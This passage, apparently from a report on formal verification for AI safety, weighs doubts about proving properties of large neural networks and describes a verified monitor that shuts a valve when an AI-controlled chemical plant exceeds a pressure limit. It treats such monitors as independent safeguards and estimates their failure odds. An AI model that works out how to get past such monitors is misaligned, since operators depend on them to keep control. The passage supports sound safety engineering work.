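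Feakins and colleagues doubt that formal methods can cope with large general-purpose neural networks, and cite long-standing concerns about their practicality even for more modest software. Those concerns are now much weaker for ordinary programs, since AI agents write millions of lines of machine-checked proofs about widely used software. But these proofs need only a model of a processor, while proofs about an AI assistant would need a model of the people and institutions it might affect. Lee and colleagues note that AI developers also have no full specification of an AI model's behaviour to start from. The verifier has therefore advanced much further than the world model or the specification.

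The approach is more convincing for a small safeguard in a limited setting. For example, an AI system might control the pressure in a chemical plant while a separate program closes a valve whenever the pressure passes a fixed limit. The world model then has to describe the sensor, the valve and the tank, and the specification is a single number. Littlewood and Rushby describe tools that can generate such a monitor from a formal requirement and guarantee that it meets that requirement. They recommend taking the requirement from the safety case for the whole system, because detailed requirements for individual components often contain the mistakes. The developer could then test the AI system to estimate p_A and use the proof as evidence that q_B is small. C would have to cover anything that could make both fail, such as a fault in their shared pressure sensor.
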